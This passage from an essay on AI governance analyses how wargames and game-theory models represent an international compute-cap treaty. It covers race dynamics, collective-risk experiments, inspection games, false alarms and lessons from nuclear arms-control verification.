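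Rubel finds that players are generally more aggressive than real commanders. In a game, nobody dies, no subordinate protests at being put in danger, and players have nothing to plan for after the last move. In Cold War games, the American side often lost its landing forces because players had left them in exposed positions. In the crisis games described to WGBH, however, players may have been less aggressive than real leaders. So an analyst can't correct for bias by assuming that real leaders would always be a bit more careful than players. Nor can a designer assume that recruiting worried players will offset the effect of framing the game as a race. A designer could easily test that effect by giving two groups the same rules, titled "The Race" for one and "The Treaty" for the other.

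### What designers can do about it

If a designer publishes a game's rules, critics can calculate the point at which the best choice changes. In the treaty choice above, racing is the better option if the chance of catastrophe is below about 35%, given the other assumptions in the first row. That threshold is a much more useful result than "players raced", because people who disagree about AI can accept it and then argue about whether the real chance is above or below 35%.

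Letting players challenge the rules also helps, but Rubel has seen players "fight the scenario", which means complaining about the set-up so that they have an excuse if they lose. An organiser should therefore collect objections both before and after play, and give more weight to those that the winners share.

The next step is to run rival versions of the game. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe a RAND crisis game that they recorded for later analysis and designed so that researchers could change key variables and run it again. An article in War on the Rocks now calls for similar control of variables in games that include AI players, and for enough runs to allow statistical tests. The people who write the rival version of a treaty game should include someone who expects the treaty to fail.

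Organisers can then report which results survived. In "Optimal China", Taiwan suddenly became more important after missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained. If a month's output normally adds 3% to the world's stock, and strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, the same output adds 12%. This finding would probably survive, because it is true whichever government is worried about AI, provided the factories are still standing.

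Honest reporting is hard because sponsors have reasons to prefer some results. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a doctrine can be an objective. A game designed to alarm officials about AI could therefore count as healthy without providing evidence about whether they should be alarmed.

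Rubel gives two examples of games that contradicted assumptions their sponsors did not want to give up. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly suggested that the American fleet would need island bases on its way across the Pacific to fight Japan. The navy took years to give up the idea of sailing straight to the Philippines. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, someone at a Japanese wargame asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. The planners had no time to start again and did not even order wider searches.

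*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, lists four necessary but insufficient conditions for a valid game: objectives that suit a game, play that follows the design, honest and complete reporting, and acceptance by the sponsor. The last condition seems misplaced, since a sponsor may reject a game because of its findings. Rubel would rather have people with no stake in the result analyse the game and report directly to the head of the sponsoring organisation, before the staff can soften the findings.

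### Which games pass

Two games that are not about AI, SIGNAL and *World Climate*, answer the sceptics relatively well, and SIGNAL comes closest. Its rules were fixed, its designers ran two versions hundreds of times, and Reddie and Goldblum reported that a survey on the same question produced a different result. *World Climate* does well because its model can be tested against a record and players can change some of the assumptions.

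Among the AI games, the Strategy Builder is the most explicit about the danger it assumes, because the player chooses it. But its bonuses and penalties for combining policies are still Stennett's own guesses. The AI Futures organisers are the most willing to try rival versions, and Kokotajlo has encouraged a critic to write one. Their exercise would be far more persuasive if they logged the facilitator's rulings and repeated each version with new players.

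*Intelligence Rising* has a technology tree and dice that outsiders could examine, but its developers' review pooled 43 games and relied on what three facilitators remembered. Sorting the games by who ran them would be an easy first test of the facilitators' influence. If players fought over Taiwan in most of one facilitator's games but few of another's, the facilitators would probably be the reason.

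RAND's Day After sessions differ because the script continues whatever the participants advise. Rubel insists that a wargame must produce more than a record of what people said, and insiders call an event that doesn't a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". RAND calls its sessions tabletop exercises, so it doesn't claim that they produce more than such a record, but it could still use them to test an assumption. In *Two Moonshots*, participants' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. RAND could tell half the groups that the lead would last and the other half that it would vanish within a year, then count how many in each half recommended an understanding with China.

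## Does play capture the problem of coordination?

A treaty game captures the problem of coordination only if its payoffs match those governments face. If RAND told half its groups that a lead in AGI would last and the other half that it would soon disappear, the first half would probably face a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game.

The same rivals can face both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, also called a "stag hunt". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the example of nuclear weapons. Deciding whether to build them was a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them was a stag hunt, because each side could retaliate after an attack and so neither gained by striking first. Similarly, two governments might be tempted to cheat on chip limits and still agree quite easily not to release an AI system that neither could control.

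### When restraint pays

With the payoffs used earlier, a state in the assurance game should hold back if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it should not hold back, however confident it is that its rival will.

Repetition can change that. Let *d* be the chance that another round follows the present one, and suppose that both states follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means holding back until the other side races and then racing for ever. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round. A state that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in each round after that:

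restraint = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

racing = 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

Both come to 6 when *d* is one half. Above that, restraint yields more, because a state loses more from years of mutual racing than it gains from one year's lead. Restraint only works if nobody knows which round is the last. In the two-state game, players who expect a race in year 3, the last year, have no reason to hold back in year 2, and the same logic then applies to year 1.

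A decisive prize also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose that a state racing against a restrained rival has a chance *w* of gaining a lead that the rival can never close. If it succeeds, it gets 5 in every later round as well. If it fails, the rival answers as before. Then

racing = *w* × 5 ÷ (1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*) × [5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)]

and restraint is at least as good only if *d* × (1 − *w*) is one half or more. With a 20% chance of a decisive lead, *d* has to be at least 0.625. With a chance above 50%, even a certain future is not enough, because the rival will probably be in no position to punish anyone.

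Nuclear arms control rarely had this problem, because a superpower that hid a few dozen warheads gained no advantage that its rival couldn't offset later. People who expect a compute treaty to last the way nuclear treaties did are assuming that *w* is small.

### What the race models assume

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a rule for telling the two dilemmas apart. In its model, two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared danger.

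The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if the inequality points the other way. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, that gain is 16.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 56 for that country, 24 for the other |
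| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

At a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. At 20, it prefers the normal pace if it expects its rival to keep to that pace too.

In this model, cooperating means developing AGI carefully, which carries none of the shared cost. A compute cap is meant to stop both countries from building AGI at all, so the model would need a third option to represent the MIRI draft. The drafters would also want the careful route to carry a cost, since they think present methods are dangerous at any pace.

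The model also assumes that a second reckless country adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues note that changing this assumption could change the game. For example, if the first country to accelerate lowers everyone's payoff by 10 and the second lowers it by another 20, each country gets only 30 when both accelerate. A country that expects its rival to accelerate now does better to hold back and get 34. Each would like to be the only one racing, a situation that game theorists call chicken. A treaty game with these payoffs would reward whoever made the first convincing threat to race.

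In a longer version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI. Suppose those returns match the prisoner's dilemma table and the shared cost is 10. By the paper's formula, a grim trigger can sustain cooperation if each round has at least a 39% chance of passing without AGI. If *A* and *B* are ten times larger, that chance has to be at least 87%. Negotiators who believe AGI is both imminent and enormously valuable will therefore find it hardest to rely on future punishment.

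In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) look at the number of competitors and what they know about each other. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus care builds the first AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's level of care. Unlike mere profit-seekers, teams also have a degree of enmity, which measures how much they mind another team's success. At the maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

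The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2.

| What teams know about skill | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra knowledge is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to neglect safety, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for far more than the speed gained by neglecting safety. With *µ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

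Putting every team's progress on a public board may therefore make a game more dangerous than letting teams advance in secret. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She argues that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners.

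Kreps is mainly worried about miscalculation between states, whereas Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of an unsafe AI. Openness could make miscalculation less likely and an unsafe AI more likely. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't make agreements, so the result is not an argument against inspectors who check whether a state has kept a promise.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage. In Root's first model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds repeated rounds, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the rivalry worse. Repetition helps in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't here, so a longer game may not produce more trust. Conditions for cooperation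 appear only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

If a facilitator allowed sabotage but left out the danger that all players share, a treaty would probably fail. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Players could test this proposal only in a game where they could make those moves and benefit from them.

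### Shared danger in the laboratory

Root and the other RAND modellers agree that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation rational. Experimenters have tested whether real people cooperate when they face such a danger.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the group's payments reached €120, a fair share of which was €20 each, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they risked losing it all.

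| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money if everyone pays a fair share | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

In the last two rows, a group gained nothing on average by reaching the target, so failure is easy to understand. The first row is more worrying. Cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing and everyone could see the target, yet half the groups fell slightly short. Players had waited for others to pay and left too much for the final rounds.

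Later experiments had more success with a known target. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), every group reached the target when players knew exactly where it was. Groups generally did worse when players were uncertain of its position.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found the same contrast in groups of ten. Groups that knew where the danger threshold was nearly always stayed clear of it, even if they didn't know how bad crossing it would be. When groups didn't know where it was, cooperation collapsed. According to *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, published by EfD, a network of environmental economists, this explains why countries can agree on a goal for avoiding climate catastrophe and then act as though they were unaware of the risk.

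Players have less reason to contribute when they don't know where the threshold lies. Suppose that catastrophe costs each player €15 and that one more unit of effort costs €1. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, that unit saves its contributor €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of 100 units, the same unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents, so each player would rather leave it to somebody else. The extra unit is worth more than it costs only if the range is narrower than 15 units.

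Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero for countries to escape the prisoner's dilemma, and that science could not reduce it that far. Still, Barrett and Dannenberg found that an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than a danger that grew gradually.

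### A compute cap is a different kind of threshold

The threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's games is the point at which catastrophe begins. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that when countries know where that point is, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it. A compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also an exact number, but negotiators choose it, and nothing terrible happens to a state merely because it trains a model just above it. An exact cap makes violations easier to define, but the treaty still depends on other states to punish them.

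Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a system that escapes control, or whether there is a single threshold. Suppose the danger begins somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, with an equal chance for each tenfold step. If the cap lies in that range, a state that trains a system with twice the compute the cap allows adds about 7.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. A cautious government would find that unacceptable, but one that feared losing the race might accept it, and then accept the next doubling too.

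In the two-state game, players know exactly how capable a system their state can control and what the odds are beyond that limit, which probably makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality. A designer could draw the safety score from a deck and leave the card face down until a system is running. If players then broke the cap more often, the game's results would match those from the laboratory.

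AI also differs from the laboratory games because one state's restraint can't make up for another's defection. When one of Milinski's players paid too little, another could pay more and save the group, but extra American restraint would not offset a dangerous system trained by China. Every state with enough chips has to hold back, so a single defector matters far more than in the games.

### Governments that cannot speak for everyone at home

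Real negotiators need the consent of people at home, who may want something else. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) examined this with groups of 18 players, divided into six "countries" of three, who played three ten-round climate games. When countries chose representatives, whom they could replace between games, voters tended to favour selfish ones. These representatives paid less than their share and stood firm, and fairer players made up nearly all the shortfall.

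Voters who choose a tough negotiator may be acting sensibly in a climate game, because other players can make up for a shortfall. In a compute treaty, where nobody else can make up for a breach, the same choice could wreck the agreement. A two-state game would not show this unless each player answered to voters who could remove them.

Lower-level officials can also undermine a promise that their government means to keep. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty called *A Narrow Path*, under which each country would have an AI regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The regulator could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. One critic of the plan thinks such independence is unrealistic in China, because party leaders, ministries and favoured businesses can all pressure regulators.

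Local government is another weak point. China's leaders began a plan to clean the air in 2013, but officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local firms. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI laboratory that brings a province jobs and prestige could expect similar protection. It might also train several smaller models, each below the compute threshold, and merge them after an audit.

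The critic suggests that a treaty should require competence, openness and outside supervision instead of independence. One model is China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside agencies that belong to party-led ministries. The critic also thinks the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle to international governance, so the point about domestic politics applies to both sides.

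This problem fits into the assurance game. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing intends to comply and 60% sure that Beijing can make its provinces and companies obey. The chance of Chinese restraint is then 48%, just under the 50% Washington needs for restraint to be its better choice. Better control within China would save the treaty even if Washington's view of Beijing's intentions stayed the same. A designer could represent this with a third player, a provincial governor who scores points for growth and decides what inspectors see.

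Companies should have their own players for the same reason, as they do in *Intelligence Rising*. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would set standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable. They think conventional arms control is poorly suited to AI because military and civilian systems look alike, so inspectors would have to pry into both military and commercial secrets.

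Firms would join the cartel to win government contracts, avoid exclusion from rich markets and get state help with the costs. A game could test whether those incentives are enough by giving company players a profit target and letting them refuse to join. But this kind of cartel would not limit training compute, so its success would not show that firms would accept a compute cap.

### Other countries and side payments

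Adding countries can make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if every other state also holds back, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. A state facing six others then has a 53% chance that all of them hold back. With seven others, the chance falls to 48%, and restraint is no longer the better choice in the assurance game. This assumes that the states decide independently. In reality, a state may join because its allies have, or leave because a rival has, and two-player games leave out both possibilities.

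National interests can change too. China currently depends on foreign technology to produce the best chips at scale, so it has a strong reason to stay in a treaty that offers access to them. If it learns to make them itself, that access loses its value, and the United States may then worry more about a Chinese exit. A game designer could model this by reducing one state's dependence on imports each year instead of keeping both sides' payoffs fixed.

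Payments between states can also make a treaty hold. In the prisoner's dilemma table, suppose each state promises to pay the other 2.5 for holding back. If both hold back, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If only one holds back, the racing state gets 5 but owes its rival 2.5, so each ends up with 2.5. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does. A fine of the same size would also remove the temptation to cheat, but it would leave a trusting state with nothing if its rival cheated anyway.

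A state that has just won the race may refuse to pay, and nobody may be able to force it to. The same problem applies to promises to share the benefits of AGI with everyone who signs a treaty. To make these promises credible, the parties would have to hand over something valuable in advance, perhaps by storing chips or money in a country they all trust. A game in which players can trade only promises would not show the difference between a promise and a deposit.

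### What live players add

Whether two governments in an assurance game hold back or race depends partly on what they say to each other and whether they believe it. The mathematics can't determine the outcome. Live play is most useful here because people can make offers, notice hesitation and change their minds.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment much like Milinski's, with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people. Each person had 40 units of money, and the group reached its target if everyone invested two units in each of ten rounds. Only some groups could exchange simple messages. As the title suggests, even this limited communication helped people who would otherwise have invested too little.

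Talk may help less when the danger is uncertain. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew the threshold closely followed their pledges. Groups that did not know the threshold pledged less than they had proposed, then paid less than they had pledged. The organiser of a treaty exercise could record all three amounts to see whether an agreement failed because it was too weak from the start or because players broke it.

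Anger can matter as much as trust. Under a grim trigger strategy, a betrayed state races for ever, although it would gain by forgiving the breach and returning to mutual restraint. A rival who expects calm calculation may therefore doubt the threat. But a player who has just discovered a hidden cluster may be angry enough to carry out the threat anyway, and knowing that people do this can deter cheating. Anger can also end a treaty over an honest mistake, which a payoff table that assumes perfectly informed states would not show. In larger games, players can also form coalitions, and some may sign because they are afraid of being isolated.

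A designer cannot learn from any of this what winning the race is really worth. Milinski's students risked €40 at most, and players of a treaty game usually risk only points. The true values of *A*, *B* and *c* depend on technology that does not exist yet, so play cannot reveal them. Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about such values, even when those beliefs are wrong.

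An exercise with officials can uncover those beliefs, as *Two Moonshots* did, if the organiser doesn't override them with a scoresheet. Before play, each official could privately rank four outcomes: both states hold back, both race, only their own state races, or only the rival does. Officials who rank racing alone first see a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it, while those who prefer mutual restraint but would race if the rival did see an assurance game. If the two delegations rank the outcomes differently, the organiser will know before the first offer that they see the problem differently.

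## Does play capture the problem of verification?

In an assurance game, a state holds back only if it is confident that its rival is holding back too, and much of that confidence has to come from verification. Treaty games often use a die roll to decide whether verification succeeds. In the two-state game, inspectors find the hidden cluster on a roll of 4 or more. The roll leaves out how the inspectors got in, what the host let them see, and whether the accused player accepts their findings.

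A die is still a reasonable starting point, because it raises the question of how often inspectors must succeed to deter a state from cheating, which mathematicians have studied since the 1960s.

### The inspection game

Melvin Dresher of RAND devised the first inspection game in 1962 to study arms-control agreements. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a contest between an inspector and a smuggler that lasts a fixed number of periods. The inspector can inspect in only some of them. The smuggler may attempt one illegal act, knows how many inspections the inspector has, and learns of each one as it happens. The inspector wins a point for catching the smuggler, nothing if the smuggler acts unobserved, and something in between if the smuggler never acts.

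Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspector gets half a point if nothing illegal happens. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the smuggler can safely act in the other. The best plan is to choose at random, with a one-in-three chance of inspecting in the first period and a two-in-three chance of inspecting in the second.

A compute treaty could raise the same problem. The MIRI draft obliges a state to open suspect sites at most 20 times a year, so a rival that has used up its requests by October has none left until January. Players of the two-state game never have to decide when to use an inspection, because each state automatically gets one a year. A designer could instead give each player four inspections to use over twelve monthly turns.

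In 1966 Michael Maschler made the game more like a treaty by dropping Dresher's assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. Real inspectors and honest states both benefit when nobody cheats. Maschler also let the inspector announce in advance how likely an inspection is in each period, without revealing the dates. The smuggler then does best to obey the law as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that states also learn the inspection procedures in advance under several international safeguards systems. A survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir describes how the theory has since been applied to auditing and environmental monitoring.

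The condition for deterrence is simple. Let *g* be what a state gains by cheating undetected, *p* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *D* the chance that they do. If honesty is worth zero, then

expected value of cheating = (1 − *D*) × *g* − *D* × *p*

Cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of detection, *D*, is at least *g* ÷ (*g* + *p*), where *g* is the gain from undetected cheating and *p* is the penalty for being caught. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8, a 20% chance of detection is enough. If each inspection catches half of all violations, inspectors have to visit in 40% of periods to reach that 20%.

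A designer might raise the gain to 32 for a state that expects to win the AI race. The required chance of detection would then be 80%, but even an inspection in every period catches only half of violations. The treaty would need a penalty of at least 32 or much better inspection. Three inspections per period would be enough, since together they would catch seven in eight violations, provided that a violation missed by one was no more likely to be missed by the others.

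The two-state game has hardly any penalty, since a state that is caught keeps the model it trained. If inspections don't deter cheating in this game, it is because the designer set *p* too low, so the result isn't evidence that inspections fail in general.

Governments can't look up *g* and *p* either. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) notes that in many applications such values can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. The values also differ between states. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, nevertheless wanted a single detection probability to cover states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". An organiser who gives every state in a treaty game the same inspection rate makes the same mistake,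 unless the states have the same reasons to cheat.

### When inspectors arrive too late

The formula leaves out when inspectors find a violation. The IAEA's stated aim is to deter states "by the risk of early detection", and Avenhaus and Krieger show what early detection involves at European stores of spent nuclear fuel.

Each store holds between 80 and 190 sealed casks. A single fuel element contains roughly enough plutonium for a weapon, so even one broken seal matters. Inspectors check everything at the end of the year and may make shorter visits every three months. If one of 100 casks has a broken seal, an inspector who checks 50 has a 50% chance of finding it.

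Suppose the inspectors want to detect a theft within six months on average, even if the thief chooses the best moment to start. They could make one extra visit a year and check 84 seals, make two and check 50 each time, or make three and check 46 each time. At five minutes a seal, the single visit would take seven hours, and each of the three visits would take nearly four. One visit involves the least checking, although travel and overnight stays could change which plan is cheapest.

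Random timing helps a little. If one perfectly reliable extra visit always happens in the middle of the year, a thief can expect to go undetected for six months. If inspectors instead pick one of the three quarterly dates at random, using the best probability for each, the average falls to five and a half months.

A compute treaty would need much faster detection. At the chip speed used for the two-state game, a thousand chips reach the MIRI cap in 29 days, so even perfect inspections every three months could come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this kind of problem with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. If the critical time is a month, a visit that finds the cluster in the third month may help punish the cheat but can't prevent the training run. This is a strong argument for the continuous monitoring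 in the MIRI draft.

Inspectors who can only check a sample are more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. If one of 1,000 declared racks of chips is breaking the rules, they have to check 900 to have a 90% chance of finding it. If ten are, checking about 205 gives them the same chance of finding at least one. A game in which one die roll covers every cluster, large or small, leaves out this difference.

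### An alarm that is usually wrong

In the two-state game, inspectors may miss a cluster, but they never report one that isn't there. Real inspectors interpret measurements and sometimes raise false alarms.

Suppose that 5% of states are cheating. Inspectors detect 90% of the cheating states but raise a false alarm about 10% of the honest ones. In 1,000 inspections of different states, the results would be as follows.

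| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Complying | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are correct. The inspectors are fairly accurate, but most alarms concern honest states because these far outnumber the cheating ones.

During a game, this can start an argument in which both sides quote correct figures. North receives an alarm about South and says that the inspectors catch nine cheats in ten. South replies that two alarms in three are false. If North already thought there was an even chance that South was cheating, it should now be 90% sure. An observer who had put the chance at 1% should raise it only to about 8%. The same alarm has widened the gap between their estimates from 49 percentage points to about 82.

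South also knows whether it is innocent but can't easily prove its innocence, because no single site visit can rule out a secret cluster elsewhere in the country. A second alarm helps if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same accuracy, two alarms in a row would be right 81% of the time. If an unusual but legal computer system triggered both, though, the second adds nothing.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Avenhaus and Okada include the harm that they do to an honest state. If *a* is the chance of a false alarm and *f* is what it costs the state, the required chance of detection becomes

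*D* ≥ (*g* + *f* × *a*) ÷ (*g* + *p*)

If a state gains 2 by cheating undetected and loses 8 if caught, a 10% chance that an honest state loses 5 to a false alarm raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 20% to 25%. This is because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Inspectors who lower their standard of proof to catch more cheats will usually raise more false alarms, which offsets part of the benefit.

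If the two-state game included false alarms and players treated one as a discovery of cheating, trust would drop by 4 and the treaty would lapse. With a 10% chance of a false alarm at each inspection, about a third of treaties would collapse before the third year even if neither state ever cheated. Players would need some way to discuss an alarm before they responded to it.

Wasil and colleagues describe how the first START treaty between Washington and Moscow provided for a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts, which met confidentially several times a year to settle questions about compliance. A facilitator could do the same by sending the two players to another room with an engineer for ten minutes before anyone announces an accusation. Unlike a die roll, this would make the outcome depend on whether the accused can offer a credible explanation and whether the accuser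 can accept it without looking weak.

### Secrets at the disarmament talks

An accuser may also have evidence it can't show. If North learned of a cluster from a spy, its accusation could expose the spy. Governments faced this kind of problem throughout the Cold War, and one of them paid mathematicians to study it.

Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns worked on the dynamics of arms-control negotiations under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side in such talks knew exactly what an agreement would be worth to it, because it was unsure of the other side's arsenal and ability to build more weapons. Their work led to a general theory of repeated games in which some players know things that others don't.

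One of its main ideas is that acting on a secret can give it away. Suppose South has two weapons and only South knows which one is valuable. In each round of talks, South chooses one to protect and North chooses one to demand. South gains a point if it protects the valuable weapon and North demands the other. If there is only one round, South should protect the valuable weapon and will earn half a point on average, because North has to guess.

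If the talks go on for years, South will reveal which weapon matters by protecting the same one every time. North will then demand that weapon in every round, and South will gain almost nothing. South does better by ignoring what it knows and tossing a coin, which gains it an average of a quarter of a point per round for as long as the talks last.

A treaty game with three turns therefore encourages players to use their secret information at once, whereas real governments may keep theirs secret for years. North might keep quiet about a small violation to protect a source who could later warn of a large one. To allow for this, an organiser could give a player an informant card that works every turn until the player cites it in public. The theory can show when silence is the better choice, but organisers have to run the game to see whether an angry player manages to stay silent.

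### Rehearsing with dummy warheads

Governments have also rehearsed inspections with real buildings, equipment and guards. Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on how a state without nuclear weapons could check that another state had dismantled a warhead. This is difficult because the inspectors must not learn how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

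In the main exercise, in Norway in 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, an imaginary nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons and sent the inspectors. The weapon was a mock-up with a radioactive source in place of plutonium. The swap protected real secrets, since Norway had no warhead designs to give away. It also meant that British specialists had to draw conclusions from what a cautious host let them see.

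The two countries practised "managed access", in which the host escorts the inspectors, covers sensitive objects and decides which areas they may enter. Inspectors cannot tell by looking whether a host has covered something to protect a secret or to hide a violation.

A card game can show how much it matters whether the host can choose which rooms to close to inspectors. Ten cards are laid face down to represent the rooms of a site, one of which may contain a violation. If there is a violation, an inspector who turns over three cards at random has a 30% chance of finding it. If the host can first declare any two rooms off limits, a guilty host will always include the room with the violation. The chance of finding it then falls to zero, although the inspector can still enter 80% of the site. A treaty game that gave inspectors a good die roll because they had "80% access" would greatly overstate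 their chance of success.

The British and Norwegian teams developed a device called an information barrier to deal with the problem. It measures the radiation from a closed container and shows a green or red light, so the inspectors learn only whether the object meets an agreed test. In the card game, the facilitator would look at the covered cards and answer yes or no, which restores the 30% chance if the inspector can choose those cards too. But both players trust the facilitator, and two governments have no such person. The two teams designed the device together because the host may suspect that it records secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the light.

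Confidence in a dismantlement also depends on an unbroken record. Seals, tags and cameras can show that the object that entered a workshop is the one inspectors saw in storage. They can't show that it was a real warhead, so a small doubt about that at the start remains at the end. A separate die roll for each inspection leaves out this dependence on earlier steps.

In October 2017, Britain and Norway joined Sweden and the United States for a larger exercise, LETTERPRESS, at RAF Honington, a British air base. A multinational team carried out the inspection on a working military site, where safety rules and guards limit what visitors can do. A team like this has to agree on what it has seen before it can report. Its members may disagree about how much doubt is acceptable, since a country that fears the host will want more proof than an ally.

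These rehearsals were among friendly countries, so they are better evidence about procedures than about how rivals would behave. A Norwegian host playing Torland had no real warheads to hide and no hostile government watching. They can show that an information barrier works and that an inspection fits into a working day, but not whether the US government would believe a green light from such a device in China.

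### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

Inspectors of a compute treaty would face a similar conflict between openness and secrecy. They would need to know what a data centre's chips are doing, but the same chips may hold a company's best model or a government's military plans.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which kinds of AI agreements states could verify. To make the problem hard, they assumed that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spies will use AI for work they want to keep secret, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

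| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or transfer AI chips | Yes, if the sender can accept the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

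A compute cap belongs in the fourth row. This seems to contradict *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which calls verification practical and considers its treaty technically sufficient if states adopted it now. Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to both this draft and the work by Harack and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how much intrusion each expects governments to tolerate. The MIRI draft starts by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips and accepts that this could leak sensitive information. Harack and colleagues look for methods that a government could accept while using the same chips for secret work.

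The main proposals differ in what they can observe and in how soon they could be ready.

| Method | What it can observe | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large data centres, power supplies and investment in chips | In use, but can't reliably tell what the chips compute |
| Registers and supply-chain tracking | Where chips go and who owns them | Practical for new chips, because few firms make them; governments would have to search for many existing ones |
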